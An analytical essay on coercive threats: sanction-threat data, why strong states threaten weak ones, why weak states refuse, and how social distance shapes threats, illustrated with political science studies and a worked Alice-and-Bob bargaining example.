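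Snyder and Borghard use the Suez crisis of 1956 as an example of a democracy backing down without its public punishing the leader. In the Iran hostage crisis the public did punish the leader, but a case like this supports the theory only if the public was punishing the empty threat itself rather than the policy. The same difficulty arises in the Fashoda crisis of 1898, when Britain faced France over the upper Nile. The British prime minister published his uncompromising letters to the French, which seemed to make it harder for him to back down. But the public and part of his cabinet had already been demanding a hard line, so a retreat would have hurt him politically even without the letters.

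Defenders of the theory reply that leaders avoid threats that could expose them to a heavy penalty, so the largest audience costs never appear in the record. Snyder and Borghard think this goes too far, because leaders do sometimes fail to carry out threats, and researchers can observe what happens to those leaders afterwards. Their result is compatible with Tomz's, since people may well dislike empty threats while leaders word their threats so loosely that it is rarely clear they have broken one. In that case, audience costs probably explain few of the cases in which states carry out their threats, and vague wording helps explain why governments can abandon so many.

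### How often states impose the sanctions they threaten

The largest systematic record covers economic sanctions, which are restrictions on trade, aid, travel or finance that one state uses to make another change its policy. *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014) describes TIES, a dataset of 1,412 cases. The researchers searched newspaper indexes and news digests for possible cases, wrote a summary of each, and had coders classify it.

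A case begins when one or more states threaten a single target with sanctions, or impose them without warning. Even one legislator can make the threat, and it can be vague as long as it identifies the offending behaviour and the possibility of sanctions. The case ends when the target satisfies the sender (the state making the threat), or when the sender lifts the sanctions or clearly drops the threat. If the researchers find no mention of a threatened sanction for a year, they treat the case as closed and count any later threat as a new case.

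Senders imposed sanctions in 845 cases (60%) and only threatened them in 567 (40%). The first version of the data, which Morgan, Bapat and Krustev (2009) introduced in *The Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions, 1971—2000*, had almost the same proportions, with sanctions imposed in 527 of 888 cases.

Senders left at least 40% of their threats unexecuted. This figure is a minimum because some of the 845 cases began without a threat, and excluding them from the total raises the share. The article does not say how many such cases there were, so the table shows how the share changes with the number of unannounced sanctions.

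| Sanctions imposed without a threat (assumed) | Cases with a threat | Target complied or settled before sanctions | No sanctions and no known success | Sanctions imposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,412 | 19% | 22% | 60% |
| 200 | 1,212 | 22% | 25% | 53% |
| 400 | 1,012 | 26% | 30% | 44% |

Even in the last row, senders impose sanctions in 59% of the cases where the target had not already settled. Responders in the Virginia Tech experiment punished 43% of the grabs that followed a threat. States may follow through more often because sanctions cost a large economy little, or because a law requires them. But the figures for states are rough, because the fourth column includes cases whose outcome the researchers could not determine, and some of those targets may have complied.

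Morgan and colleagues count 576 successes if negotiated settlements are included, 262 before the sender imposed sanctions and 314 after. If unknown outcomes are treated as failures, the success rate was 46% in cases that ended with a threat and 37% in cases where sanctions were imposed. The total falls to 384 successes if only full or partial acquiescence counts.

### Which threats enter the record

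On the TIES project's website, Morgan, Bapat and colleagues explain that a target who would give in to sanctions can usually foresee this and give in to the threat, so the sender is more likely to end up imposing sanctions on targets who will resist them. *Talking to the Hand* (Morgan and Kobayashi 2021) describes a model of this process by Morgan and Miers. The lower success rate of imposed sanctions therefore does not mean that carrying out a threat makes it less effective.

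Suppose a sender threatens 100 targets. Sixty-five are weak and would give in soon after sanctions began, while 35 are tough and never would. Imposing sanctions gains the sender 7 against a weak target and loses it 3 against a tough one. A weak target gains 2 if it holds out and the sender backs down, and loses 3 if sanctions force it to give in later. In equilibrium, the numbers work out as follows:

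| Outcome | Targets |
|---|---|
| Weak target complies with the threat | 50 |
| Target holds out and the sender backs down | 30 |
| Sender imposes sanctions and a weak target gives in | 6 |
| Sender imposes sanctions and a tough target resists | 14 |

Fifteen weak targets hold out alongside the 35 tough ones, so 30% of the resisters are weak. The sender is then indifferent between punishing a resister and backing down, because the expected gain if the target is weak (0.3 × 7) equals the expected loss if it is tough (0.7 × 3). It punishes 40% of resisters, which leaves weak targets indifferent between resisting and yielding, because the expected gain from escaping punishment (0.6 × 2) equals the expected loss from being punished (0.4 × 3). Imposed sanctions work 30% of the time, but that rate understates the sender's success. It gets its way with 56 of the 100 targets, since 50 yield to the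 threat and 6 yield to sanctions.

This pattern is much weaker in the TIES data, where fewer than half of successes come from the threat alone, compared with nine in ten in the example. Morgan and Kobayashi also tested whether states behave as the model requires. If imposing sanctions became more expensive for the sender, for example, more weak targets should call its bluff, so fewer threats should succeed. They found no support for this or their other hypotheses, and concluded that senders and targets may be paying very little attention to each other. Other work on the same data is more favourable to the bargaining view. *Using the Carrot as the Stick* cites a finding by Bapat and colleagues that threats of severe costs are far more effective. That result would also make sense if targets considered only what sanctions would cost them, and not whether the sender would follow through.

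Selection also affects which threats the researchers can count. A government may never need to state a threat that is certain to work. The United States has laws that penalise any country that tests a nuclear device or sponsors terrorism, and TIES includes a country only if that country breaks the rule. If such a law covered 150 countries, and two broke it and suffered sanctions, the data would contain two threats, both carried out. Counting all 150 as threats would give an execution rate of 1.3%, but most of the other 148 countries probably never considered breaking the rule. Morgan and colleagues left such cases out because including them would greatly exaggerate how well threats work.

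At the other extreme, a sender that is sure to fail has little reason to make a threat. The recorded cases therefore come mostly from disputes in which both sides had some doubt about the outcome. If states made more threats against targets that were certain to comply, the share of unfulfilled threats would rise even if states remained just as willing to impose sanctions.

Private threats are also missing. A minister who quietly warns a foreign government may leave no trace in a newspaper, whether the government gives in or it refuses and the minister lets the matter drop. If the minister imposes sanctions, they become public and may look as if they came without warning. This makes unfulfilled threats seem rarer than they are. Some of the coding rules have the opposite effect. A legislator's vague remark counts as a threat even if the government never adopted it, and a complaint that surfaces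 every two years can be counted as several unfulfilled threats. One policy can also supply many cases. Between 2000 and 2005, the United States pressed countries that had joined the International Criminal Court to exempt Americans from prosecution, and threats made under that policy account for 71 of the 186 non-trade cases from those years.

The data support the claim that states often do not carry out their sanction threats, but they cannot be used to calculate a rate for all threats, and threats of war may follow a different pattern. They are also weak evidence of how often states bluff. TIES has separate codes for a sender that capitulates before imposing sanctions and for a stalemate at that stage, but a government that meant its threat and dropped it after an ally objected could receive the same code as one that never meant it.

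## Why stronger parties threaten weaker ones, and why weaker ones refuse

Strong states direct most of their military threats at weak ones, and the weak ones often refuse. The choice of target seems easy to explain, since a threat is safer to make against a state that can do little in return. The refusals are harder to explain, because that weakness should also make the target quick to give in.

### What power consists of

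A party can be powerful because it can do a lot of harm, because it can retaliate, or because it has a good outside option, meaning it can do well without any agreement. Alice's button lets her harm Bob. Bob's button, which destroys $2,000 of her money, lets him retaliate. If he could move his savings out of her button's reach for $600, he would have an outside option, and he would never pay her more than $600.

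These kinds of power don't always go together. A terrorist group that could never threaten a country's survival may still be able to kill many people there. An employer with many applicants has an excellent outside option but may have no means of harming a worker who leaves. If it says it will hire someone else unless the worker accepts lower pay, this is often a warning rather than a threat, because the employer would gain from replacing the worker anyway.

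In Nash's formula, some of these advantages are interchangeable. If the disagreement point becomes $1,000 better for Alice or $1,000 worse for Bob, the settlement moves $500 in her favour either way. But Alice can take a better alternative without any commitment, whereas she has to commit in advance to pressing a button that costs her money.

### Why an advantage should lead to more threats

In the argument that power encourages threats, a party makes a threat if it expects to gain more from compliance than it loses from defiance. A power advantage reduces what the party loses by carrying out the threat, and so what it loses from defiance. The stronger party should therefore make more threats, unless its advantage also makes targets refuse more often or leaves it with less to demand.

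If Alice demands $1,000 and is bound to press if Bob refuses, her threat is worth making when the chance that he complies exceeds c/(1,000 + c), where c is what it costs her to carry out the threat. That chance must be above 33% if c is $500, but only above 9% if c is $100. A lower cost also makes it easier for her to bind herself. She needed a deposit of more than $500 to make her original threat believable, but $150 would be enough if c were $100.

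The premise that an advantage lowers the execution cost holds only for some kinds of power. Being safe from retaliation lowers the cost directly. A button that destroyed twice as much of Bob's money would let Alice demand more, or threaten him with a smaller chance of pressing it, but it would still cost her $500 to press.

### When the target can hit back

Bob's button, from *Factors of extortion scenarios*, shows how much retaliation matters. If he is certain to use it, carrying out the threat costs Alice $2,500 instead of $500. The ratio of his harm to her cost falls from 20 to 4.4, even counting the extra $1,000 that retaliating costs him. Her possible gain is still $1,000, so she should make the threat only if the chance that he complies is above 71%.

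Bob's retaliation has the same weakness as Alice's threat, since he gains nothing by pressing his button after he has lost everything. If Alice thinks there is an even chance that he would press it, her expected cost is $1,500 and the chance of compliance has to exceed 60%. Baumann's *Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests that people find it easier to commit themselves to retaliation than to extortion, which fits experiments in which angry subjects were willing to punish others at their own expense. Baumann also thinks that retaliation, including prosecution by the courts, may be one of the main reasons extortion is fairly rare.

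Bob could also punish any threat, even one that Alice does not carry out. She would then lose $2,000 by threatening him and could gain at most $1,000. But each punishment would cost Bob $1,000, as much as paying her, so the policy makes sense only if it prevents enough later threats. Arming himself is also risky, because Alice may not be able to tell whether he is preparing to retaliate or to make threats of his own.

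Weak parties may be able to retaliate together even when none could alone. Suppose Alice's button destroys $1,000 belonging to each of ten people instead of $10,000 belonging to Bob. If they do not help one another, she can threaten them one at a time. If all ten would retaliate for an attack on any of them, she has less to gain from each target and as much to lose as before. She could threaten them all at once, but each might then refuse, hoping the others would pay. Baumann is not confident that splitting up would protect them.

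Morton Deutsch and Robert Krauss found that giving both sides a way to threaten each other can leave them both much worse off. In *The Effect of Threat upon Interpersonal Bargaining* (1960), they had pairs of players run two trucking companies, Acme and Bolt. A completed trip earned 60 cents, minus a cent for every second it took. The short route included a stretch that only one truck could use at a time, and the long route guaranteed a loss, so the players did best if they took turns on the short one. In some pairs, only Acme had a gate that could block the other truck on the short route. In others, both companies had gates, or neither did. The table shows average earnings over 20 trips.

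| | No gates | Only Acme has a gate | Both have gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acme | $1.22 | −$1.19 | −$4.07 |
| Bolt | $0.81 | −$2.87 | −$4.69 |
| Together | $2.03 | −$4.06 | −$8.75 |

When only Acme had a gate, it did better than Bolt but worse than it did when neither had one. Bolt lost more when both had gates than when only Acme did, so its ability to retaliate evidently did not deter Acme.

However, the game is an imperfect test of threats. Closing a gate immediately blocks the other truck, so it is closer to carrying out a threat than to making one, and it does not show the other player how to get the gate opened. The players were also competing for imaginary money. When Philip Gallo repeated the game with real money in 1966, pairs generally made a profit, while those playing for imaginary money still lost heavily.

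The sociologist Edward Lawler contrasted two theories of what happens when both sides can do more harm. According to bilateral deterrence theory, each side becomes more afraid of retaliation and uses punitive tactics less. According to conflict spiral theory, each becomes more tempted to attack and more inclined to expect an attack, so both use these tactics more. Lawler, Ford and Blegen tested these predictions in bargaining experiments, reported in *Coercive Capability in Conflict* (1988). Equally strong sides used punitive tactics less often when both could do more damage, as deterrence theory predicts. Sides with unequal power used them more than sides with equal power.

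Lawler's result supports the argument about retaliation, but the trucking game seems to contradict it, possibly because a closed gate cost the other player only a few cents at a time, which may have annoyed people without frightening them. Deutsch and Krauss's design also cannot separate the effect of inequality from the effect of the number of gates, because giving Bolt a gate made the players equal and doubled the number of gates.

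### Why the strong may threaten less

A sufficiently strong party may not need to threaten at all. Suppose Alice could break into Bob's safe and take $1,000 at a cost of $20, for a gain of $980. If she instead made a threat that worked nine times in ten, and carried it out the tenth time, she would gain $850 on average. She would do better to take the money. As her advantage grows, her threats may therefore become more frequent at first and then give way to brute force.

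Weak parties sometimes comply before anyone threatens them. A small state may avoid a policy that it knows its large neighbour would punish. The neighbour's power then has its full effect, but there is no threat to record.

Weak parties may also own little that is worth demanding. If Bob had only $300, Alice's threat would be worth making only if he was more than 62.5% likely to pay, compared with 33% for a demand of $1,000. A target can sometimes deliberately limit what it has that is worth demanding. *Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests acquiring things that are no use to a threatener, such as knowledge, rather than money. But poverty protects a state less if its territory, votes or foreign policy matter to a stronger one.

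Given these considerations, the argument that an advantage encourages threats applies only when the weaker party has something the stronger one wants, will not hand it over unasked, and could inflict heavy losses on the stronger one for taking it.

### Who threatens whom among states

*Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser 2011) collects 210 episodes in which one or more states demanded that another change the status quo and threatened military force if it refused. The data exclude deterrent threats and implicit demands. They include apparent bluffs, because a target often cannot recognise a bluff until later. Counting each threatener in a coalition separately gives 242 pairs of states.

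| Threatener | Target | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major power | Minor power | 114 | 47% |
| Minor power | Minor power | 92 | 38% |
| Major power | Major power | 20 | 8% |
| Minor power | Major power | 16 | 7% |

Minor powers are the targets in 85% of these pairs, but there are many more of them to threaten. It is fairer to compare major powers' threats against minor ones with threats in the opposite direction, because the number of possible pairs is the same. Major powers threatened minor ones 114 times and received 16 threats from them, a ratio of about seven to one.

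Major powers also threatened each other surprisingly often, given how few there are. If there were seven major powers and 70 minor ones, there would be 42 possible pairs of threatener and target among the major powers, and 490 in which a major power threatened a minor one. The 20 threats between major powers would be about one for every two pairs, compared with about one for every four when major powers threatened minor ones. Major powers have interests in the same places and more to fight over, while many minor powers have no dispute with a given major power. Being stronger seems to make threats safer without giving a state a reason to make them.

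Threateners with a military advantage did not get their way more often. The threatener had the larger military budget in 163 of the 210 episodes and won full compliance in 36% of them. Threateners with the smaller budget won full compliance in 60% of their 47 episodes. States with nuclear weapons that threatened states without them succeeded in 6 of 33 cases, or 18%, while threats succeeded in 46% of all other episodes. The threatener plausibly raised the possibility of using nuclear weapons in only one of the six successes, the Soviet threat against France during the Suez crisis.

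*How Coercive Diplomacy Works* (Pauly and Weiss, 2025) puts the historical success rate of compellence at 35%. *On Death Ground* (Haun, 2010), a study of great powers' disputes with much weaker states, found that coercion succeeded just over half the time in 116 cases from 1918 to 2003. But Haun's definition of coercion includes limited uses of force as well as threats, so some of his successes came after the great power had started to carry out its threat. In both figures, partial compliance counts as a failure.

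The lower success rate of strong threateners does not prove that strength makes threats less effective. A weak state is unlikely to threaten a stronger one unless it has a special reason to expect success, and the targets that most fear a strong state may give in before it threatens them. *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats* therefore separates crises that the target could have avoided from threats that took it by surprise. If the target could have avoided the crisis, both sides had already considered each other's weapons when they decided to enter it, so the balance of weapons should not predict who wins, but it should if the threat was a surprise. The article's case studies include the American threats to Japan in 1945 and the crisis between China and the Soviet Union in 1969.

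### Larger demands and a reputation for toughness

Even without such selection, a stronger party could fail more often because it asks for more. Sechser's *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion* analyzes this possibility with a model much like Fearon's. If the threatener knows how much harm war would do to the target, greater power leads it to demand more but doesn't change how often it succeeds, because the target always complies.

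If it doesn't know, it risks the larger demand, which only a reluctant target would accept, when the probability that the target is resolute is below

(w − r)/(w + s),

where w and r are the costs of war to a reluctant and a resolute target, and s is the cost to the threatener. In Fearon's dispute over $100, these were $20, $5 and $20, so the threshold was 37.5%. Now suppose the threatener becomes stronger. War would cost it only $10, and would cost the target twice as much as before, $40 if it is reluctant and $10 if it is resolute. To keep the comparison simple, let each side still have an even chance of winning. The threshold rises to 60%.

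If half of all targets are resolute, the original threatener asks for $55 and always gets it. The stronger one could safely ask for $60, but it asks for $90. Half of its targets refuse, and each resulting war is worth $40 to it, so it averages $65, which is still more than $60. If every proportion of resolute targets from zero to one were equally likely, the original threatener would fail 7% of the time overall, and the stronger one would fail 18% of the time.

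This reasoning also implies that threats are more likely to succeed against targets with a reputation for standing firm, because a threatener that believes the reputation will ask for less. So a state may give in only because the threatener kept its demand small.

Concern for its reputation gives a target another reason to refuse. Suppose the stronger threatener will later have a similar dispute with the same target over something worth $50. A reluctant target that accepts the demand for $90 keeps $10 now but reveals that it is reluctant, so the threatener will claim 90% again and leave it with $5. If the target fights instead, it expects $10 from the war, and the threatener will take it for resolute and claim only 60% next time, leaving it $20. Fighting is therefore worth $30 in total, and complying is worth $15.

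A threatener that understood this would reduce its first demand to $75, and a reluctant target would accept. Reputation alone therefore leads to smaller demands rather than more refusals. *Goliath's Curse* (Sechser 2010) argues that military strength makes threateners tend to underestimate how much compliance would damage the target's reputation, and so fail to compensate with smaller demands or side payments. In the example, a threatener that overlooked the later dispute would demand $90, and even a reluctant target would refuse.

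Sechser's main illustration is the Soviet Union's dispute with Finland in 1939. Stalin wanted to protect Leningrad from a German attack, and demanded a naval base at Hanko, several islands and a change in the border. His negotiators pointed at islands on a map and asked which ones the Finns might give up. Stalin had several chances to accept Finnish counteroffers, but he did not expect so small a country to fight. Finland refused and the Soviet Union invaded. It eventually gained more territory than it had asked for, but perhaps 127,000 Soviet soldiers died. UVA Batten's *Putin is discovering that overwhelming military power can be a curse* compares this war with the Russian invasion of Ukraine in 2022, which also followed a failed attempt at coercion.

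### Demands that a state cannot survive

Haun argues in *Coercion, Survival, and War* that weak states refuse because of what strong states demand now, rather than what they may demand later. A great power could usually win a war against a weak state, so it has little reason to accept a settlement that gives it much less than war would. But a demand large enough to satisfy the great power may threaten the survival of the weak state, its regime or its leader, and a target will resist such a demand for as long as it can.

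Suppose a great power has a 95% chance of taking all of a weaker state's $100 in a war that would cost it $10. War is worth $85 to the great power, so it will not settle for less. If the weaker state cared only about money, it would keep $15 rather than fight for a 5% chance of keeping $100. But if losing more than $70 would end its independence, the remaining $15 is worth nothing to it, and it would rather take the 5% chance. No settlement can then satisfy both sides, even if each knows everything about the other and the great power never makes another demand.

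Haun finds this pattern in the Gulf War of 1991. Just before the ground invasion, Saddam Hussein accepted a Soviet plan that would have given his army 21 days to leave Kuwait. President George H. W. Bush insisted on 48 hours. To meet that deadline, the Iraqi army would have had to abandon its heavy weapons and prepared defences, leaving Iraq's southern border exposed and the regime open to revolt. Saddam refused, although he had been willing to give up Kuwait.

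By contrast, Haun thinks that Syria withdrew its tanks from Jordan in 1970 partly because withdrawing did not endanger its survival. He attributes the withdrawal to Jordan's defence combined with the threat of Israeli air power, backed by American forces. Sechser argues instead that mechanical breakdowns and Jordanian resistance stopped the tanks. States also sometimes give up their own land. Haun himself notes that Germany forced Czechoslovakia to do so, and that the Soviet Union did the same to the Baltic states.

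Haun lists 30 crises between 1950 and 2011 in which the United States threatened or used force against a much weaker state. The United States chose coercion in 23 of them. Threats alone failed in 13 of the 19 cases where American leaders tried them, but the United States achieved its main aims in 20 of the 30 crises. When threats alone failed, it could often get what it wanted by force or by combining threats with limited force.

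Haun gives two reasons, besides misjudgement, why a great power would make a demand that it expects the target to refuse. Preparing an invasion takes time, and a threat made in the meantime has few drawbacks and might work. A refusal can also help the great power justify a war to the United Nations and its own voters. In the last days before the ground war in 1991, the American government feared that Saddam might comply, because his army would then have survived. A demand made in the hope of a refusal is hardly a threat by the usual definition, since the state making it prefers war to compliance. If the statistics include such cases, they understate how effective coercion by strong states is when those states want the target to give in.

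### Threats that are too cheap

In *Cheap Threats* (2016), the political scientist Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain blames American failures on how little the United States risks by making threats. She argues that the country has made force easier to use through professional soldiers, private contractors, precise air power, drones and borrowed money. A government that risks little by making a threat may make one even if it cares little about the dispute, so the target cannot judge from the threat how determined the government is.

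A low execution cost can make a threat more credible, but the threat may still be too small to work. Suppose Alice has two buttons. One costs her $50 and destroys $500 of Bob's money, and the other costs her $5,000 and destroys all of it. Bob may be sure that she would press the small button, but he would rather lose $500 than pay her $1,000. Seeing her press it would also give him little evidence that she would press the large one. In Chamberlain's case studies, Saddam Hussein and Muammar Gaddafi expected the United States to bomb them for a while and then leave.

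Her statistics are weak. She reports that American compellent threats succeeded 55% of the time during the Cold War, when force was expensive, and 25% afterwards. In a review of her book, *Costly Signals, Coercion, and the Use of Force in U.S. Foreign Policy*, Sechser points out that these figures come from only 11 and 8 cases, and that chance would produce a difference at least this large about one time in five. He also disputes three of her Cold War successes: the Syrian withdrawal, a 1953 nuclear threat to China that may never have reached the Chinese government, and the 1972 threat to bomb North Vietnam. The United States had to carry out that bombing, and it led to almost the same agreement that the North had accepted three months earlier. Counting these three cases as failures lowers the Cold War success rate to 27%.

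Sechser's other objection is that war is not cheap enough for the United States. Air strikes cost it little, but occupying a country is still very expensive. In 2011 President Obama said publicly that he would not send ground troops to Libya, so Gaddafi did not have to guess how determined the United States was. In terms of the example, Bob refuses because he has good reason to believe that Alice won't press the large button, and making the small one more expensive would not change that.

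### Assurances that the strong cannot give

A target may also believe the threat but refuse because it expects no peace if it complies. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, argue that power makes a state's threats more credible but makes its assurances of peace less credible. A stronger state is more likely to win a war, but it can also more easily come back with another demand after the target complies.

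These effects can be combined in Myerson's p − q if q includes the chance that a target who complies will soon face a new threat. Suppose a moderately strong state would punish defiance with probability 0.7, and would punish or threaten again after compliance with probability 0.1. For a much stronger state, these probabilities might be 0.9 and 0.5. The stronger state is more likely to punish defiance, but the target has less reason to comply, because p − q has fallen from 0.6 to 0.4. With other numbers p − q could have risen, and Cebul and colleagues do not claim to know in general which effect is larger.

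They suggest that strong states can compensate by earning a reputation for restraint, which means leaving targets alone after they comply. One of their examples is Bismarck, who, after defeating Austria and France, set out to persuade Germany's neighbours that it wanted nothing more. For some decades this helped to prevent an alliance between France and Russia. Libya is a less encouraging example. Before giving up its nuclear programme in 2003, Gaddafi's government repeatedly asked for assurances that the United States would not seek to overthrow it, and received them, but eight years later the United States intervened militarily against him.

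To test the theory, Cebul and colleagues surveyed 1,028 Americans in March 2018. Respondents read about an imagined 2025 crisis in which China demanded that the United States recognise its claim to the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers and calls the Senkakus. The researchers randomly varied whether China or the United States was militarily stronger in the region. They also varied whether China had kept to an earlier agreement with Vietnam over another group of islands or had then pressed for more. When China was stronger, respondents found its threats more credible and its assurances less credible. When China had shown restraint towards Vietnam, they found its assurances more credible. They were more willing to accept the demand when both the threat and the assurance were credible.

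Because the researchers assigned China's strength and record at random, these results avoid the selection that affects the historical data. But the respondents were members of the public who had nothing at stake, and they belonged to one of the world's strongest states. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how people reason about a strong opponent than of how often a weak government would refuse one. Cebul and colleagues also cite historical evidence from a later study by Sechser, in which targets were more likely to resist threateners that were nearby, could project their power, or had been aggressive towards them before. All three make further demands more likely, but they could also make the original threat more frightening.

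### Telling the explanations apart

The explanations can all be right about some cases, but they disagree about what would persuade a weak target to comply.

| Why weak targets refuse | When they should comply |
|---|---|
| Strong threateners take bigger risks with their demands | The threatener asks for less |
| Compliance would damage a target's reputation | The threatener compensates it, or no later dispute is likely |
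| The demand endangers survival | The state, its regime and its leader would be safe after complying |
| The threat is too cheap to show resolve | The threatener takes a step that only a determined state would take |
| The assurance is not credible | The threatener has shown restraint, or others can hold it to its word |

A useful test would compare strong and weak threateners that make the same demand. In Sechser's bargaining model, the stronger one should succeed more often, because strong threateners' higher overall failure rate comes entirely from asking for more. Chamberlain's argument predicts that the stronger one will do worse if its strength lets it use force with little sacrifice. The theory of assurances allows either result. The overall success rates in Sechser's data can't show which prediction is right, because they combine demands of very different sizes.

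The explanations also differ on the effect of visible preparations for war. Costly troop movements should make targets more likely to comply if they refuse because they doubt the threatener's resolve, but could make them less likely to comply if they refuse because they expect an attack whatever they do. In Sechser's data, half of the threats that came with a show of force succeeded, compared with one in eight of the rest. This favours the view that doubts about resolve matter, but the shows of force may not have caused the difference. States may use them mainly in the disputes they care about most, and targets may be able to recognise those disputes anyway.

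The survival explanation predicts something different from the reputation and assurance explanations when a demand is final. If a great power orders a leader to give up office, he has no later dispute with it to worry about, but Haun would still expect him to refuse. Reputation matters only if refusing now would lead to smaller demands later. Cebul and colleagues think that many targets expect intolerable demands whatever they do, so these targets may as well fight for what they still have.

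Haun argues against the commitment explanation because, he says, great powers have usually found ways around the problem. They have formed coalitions, brought other great powers into the negotiations and exchanged concessions step by step, and in most of his cases the weak state gave in. But great powers would have needed these measures less if weak states had already trusted them, so the measures' success may also be evidence that assurances matter. Finland's refusal in 1939 is also hard to attribute to a single explanation. The Finns had reason to fear for their independence, to expect further demands and to want a reputation for resisting them, and all three would have led them to refuse.

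## How social distance affects threats

Two parties with the same weapons may threaten each other more or less readily depending on how close they are. Social distance is how little two parties care about each other, expect to meet again, share allies or know each other. These four things can vary separately. Estranged brothers may have the same relatives and know each other's weaknesses, yet care little about each other and not expect to meet again. A shopkeeper and a regular customer may expect to do business for years but know almost nothing about each other.

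The usual argument is that parties have more to lose by threatening someone close to them, so they threaten distant targets more readily. Each of the four parts offers some support for this argument, but also some reason for close parties to threaten each other.

### What closeness costs the threatener

Suppose Alice counts each dollar Bob loses as a loss of five cents to herself. Pressing the button destroys his $10,000, which adds $500 to her execution cost and doubles it to $1,000. His $1,000 payment is also worth $50 less to her. Her threat becomes harder to believe, since she would need a deposit of more than $1,000 to bind herself. But she also has another reason to leave him alone once he has paid, which makes her assurance easier to believe.

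Dislike has the opposite effects, but it helps a threatener only within narrow limits. If Alice gained five and a half cents from each dollar Bob lost, she would gain $50 by pressing after a refusal and lose $5 by pressing after he had paid, when he would have only $9,000 left to destroy. Both her threat and her assurance would be credible. Above about 5.6 cents, she would press whatever he did, so he would have no reason to pay.

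Now suppose Alice doesn't care about Bob but earns $50 a month from dealing with him, which she would lose by pressing the button. At a discount rate of 2% a month, the lost income is worth $50/0.02 = $2,500 today, which raises her execution cost to $3,000. Mutual friends could raise it too, for example by withdrawing favours worth $1,000. If Alice has bound herself to press after a refusal, the table shows how likely Bob must be to pay before the threat is worth making.

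| Alice's tie to Bob | Cost of pressing | Gain if Bob pays | Bob must be more likely to pay than |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $500 | $1,000 | 33% |
| She counts each dollar he loses as five cents | $1,000 | $950 | 51% |
| Mutual friends would withdraw $1,000 of favours | $1,500 | $1,000 | 60% |
| Pressing ends dealings worth $50 a month | $3,000 | $1,000 | 75% |

Bob might also break off their dealings just because Alice threatened him. Even if he were certain to pay, she would lose on average if the threat had more than a 40% chance of driving him away, because a 40% chance of losing $2,500 cancels out the $1,000 she would collect. *Factors of extortion scenarios* counts this loss of future trade among the costs of extortion, and suggests that potential targets protect themselves by being generally cooperative, so that others have more to lose by threatening them.

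Expecting to meet again can also be a reason to carry out a threat, because the target will remember it, but only if the relationship survives the punishment. If pressing the button ends all contact with Bob, it cannot make him more likely to pay next time. People should therefore prefer small, repeatable punishments for those they are close to, and use large ones only on people whose relationship they are willing to lose.

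### Allies and overlapping values

Whether mutual friends restrain a threatener depends on whether they side with the target. *Factors of extortion scenarios* observes that mafia members may gain respect by carrying out threats, and schoolchildren may gain status by bullying.

Experimenters tested this kind of loyalty among indigenous groups in Papua New Guinea. One person divided money with a second, and an uninvolved third person could pay to punish the first for an unfair division. These onlookers protected victims from their own group much more than victims from another group, whichever group the offender came from. Offenders expected leniency from onlookers in their own group, and they divided the money unfairly more often when the onlooker belonged to it. If threats work the same way, Alice has least to fear when she threatens an outsider in front of her own friends.

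The experiment measured punishment after an unfair act and involved no threats. Findings on group membership and punishment are also mixed. Some experiments find that people punish outsiders more harshly than insiders for the same offence against an insider. But if people punish to make others contribute to a group, they should mostly punish its members, whose better behaviour would benefit them. Competition between groups can also make people willing to pay to hurt outsiders without any strategic gain. That would make carrying out a threat against an outsider less of a sacrifice, but it could also weaken the assurance that the outsider will be spared if they comply, as when Alice dislikes Bob too much.

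Parties can also be close because they value the same things, whether or not they care about each other. If the button destroys a painting worth $10,000 to Bob and $2,000 to Alice, who likes to visit it, pressing it costs her $2,500 instead of $500. Others who love the painting may also punish her. *Factors of extortion scenarios* argues that the protection a target gets from shared values depends on how far those values overlap with those of powerful parties, not just on how many people share them. A threatener will therefore look for something that matters to the target but to nobody else who could retaliate.

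This suggests that a party could protect itself by persuading others to share its values. Baumann thinks the argument is weak, because values may become a more attractive target for extortion as they spread. A general norm against extortion would better protect people with unusual values. Onlookers who object only to the destruction of things they care about will ignore a threat against something only Bob loves, but those who object to extortion itself will defend him. Even these onlookers may tolerate threats made in retaliation.

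Most parties have an interest in such a norm as long as they don't know whether they will make threats or receive them. A party that is confident it will only make threats has no such interest. The others may each leave enforcement to someone else.

### What close parties know

Bluffing is harder when the parties know each other well. In the earlier example, where 5% of potential threateners were resolute, threats were ten times as common because Bob could not tell who was resolute. If he had been able to tell, no threats would have been carried out.

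But a threatener can use its knowledge of a target to demand more. In Fearon's dispute over $100, a challenger that knew which kind of defender it faced would raise its average from $60 to $66.25, without any fighting. A close party may also know a secret that would hurt the target, or be able to check whether the target has complied, when a more distant party might be fooled by a pretense.

Targets therefore have reason to hide how much they would put up with. In animal groups, an exploiter gains by knowing exactly how far it can push its partner before the partner leaves or fights, while the partner gains by concealing this (Cant and Johnstone, 2009, *How Threats Influence the Evolutionary Resolution of Within-Group Conflict*). When a dominant *Polistes* wasp climbs onto a subordinate, the subordinate freezes and lowers its head, which probably reveals little about its strength or willingness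 to fight.

Ignorance can also protect the target of a threat, if the threatener knows the target is ignorant. *The role of threats in animal cooperation* (Cant, 2010) suggests that dominant *Polistes* wasps may be insensitive to a subordinate's threat to leave, because they rarely leave the nest and so cannot learn how well the subordinate would do elsewhere.

### More to quarrel over

People who are close can threaten each other more often than distant parties do, even if closeness makes them less willing to threaten in any one quarrel, because they have more quarrels. Neighbours share fences and rivers, and siblings share inheritances, while strangers rarely have anything to argue about. Suppose two neighbours have ten disagreements in a decade, each with a 5% chance of leading to a threat, while two distant parties have one disagreement, with a 20% chance. The neighbours then average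 0.5 threats per decade and the distant parties 0.2.

Among states, geographical closeness has gone with more war and political closeness with less. *Dangerous Dyads* (Bremer, 1992) compared all pairs of states from 1816 to 1965 and found that, of seven conditions, sharing or nearly sharing a border mattered most for whether they went to war, and the absence of an alliance came second. Alliances may not be what reduced war, however, since states with little to fight over probably find it easier to become allies.

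Neighbours can also reach each other more easily, so a high rate of war between them does not prove that they have more disagreements. In *Territory, Contiguity, and International Conflict*, Senese (2005) used all pairs of states from 1919 to 1995 to test an explanation that combined shared borders with disputes over territory. He found strong support for it in the outbreak of disputes and partial support in the outbreak of war. The effect of a border depended markedly on whether territory was at stake, which fits the argument that neighbours have more to quarrel over.

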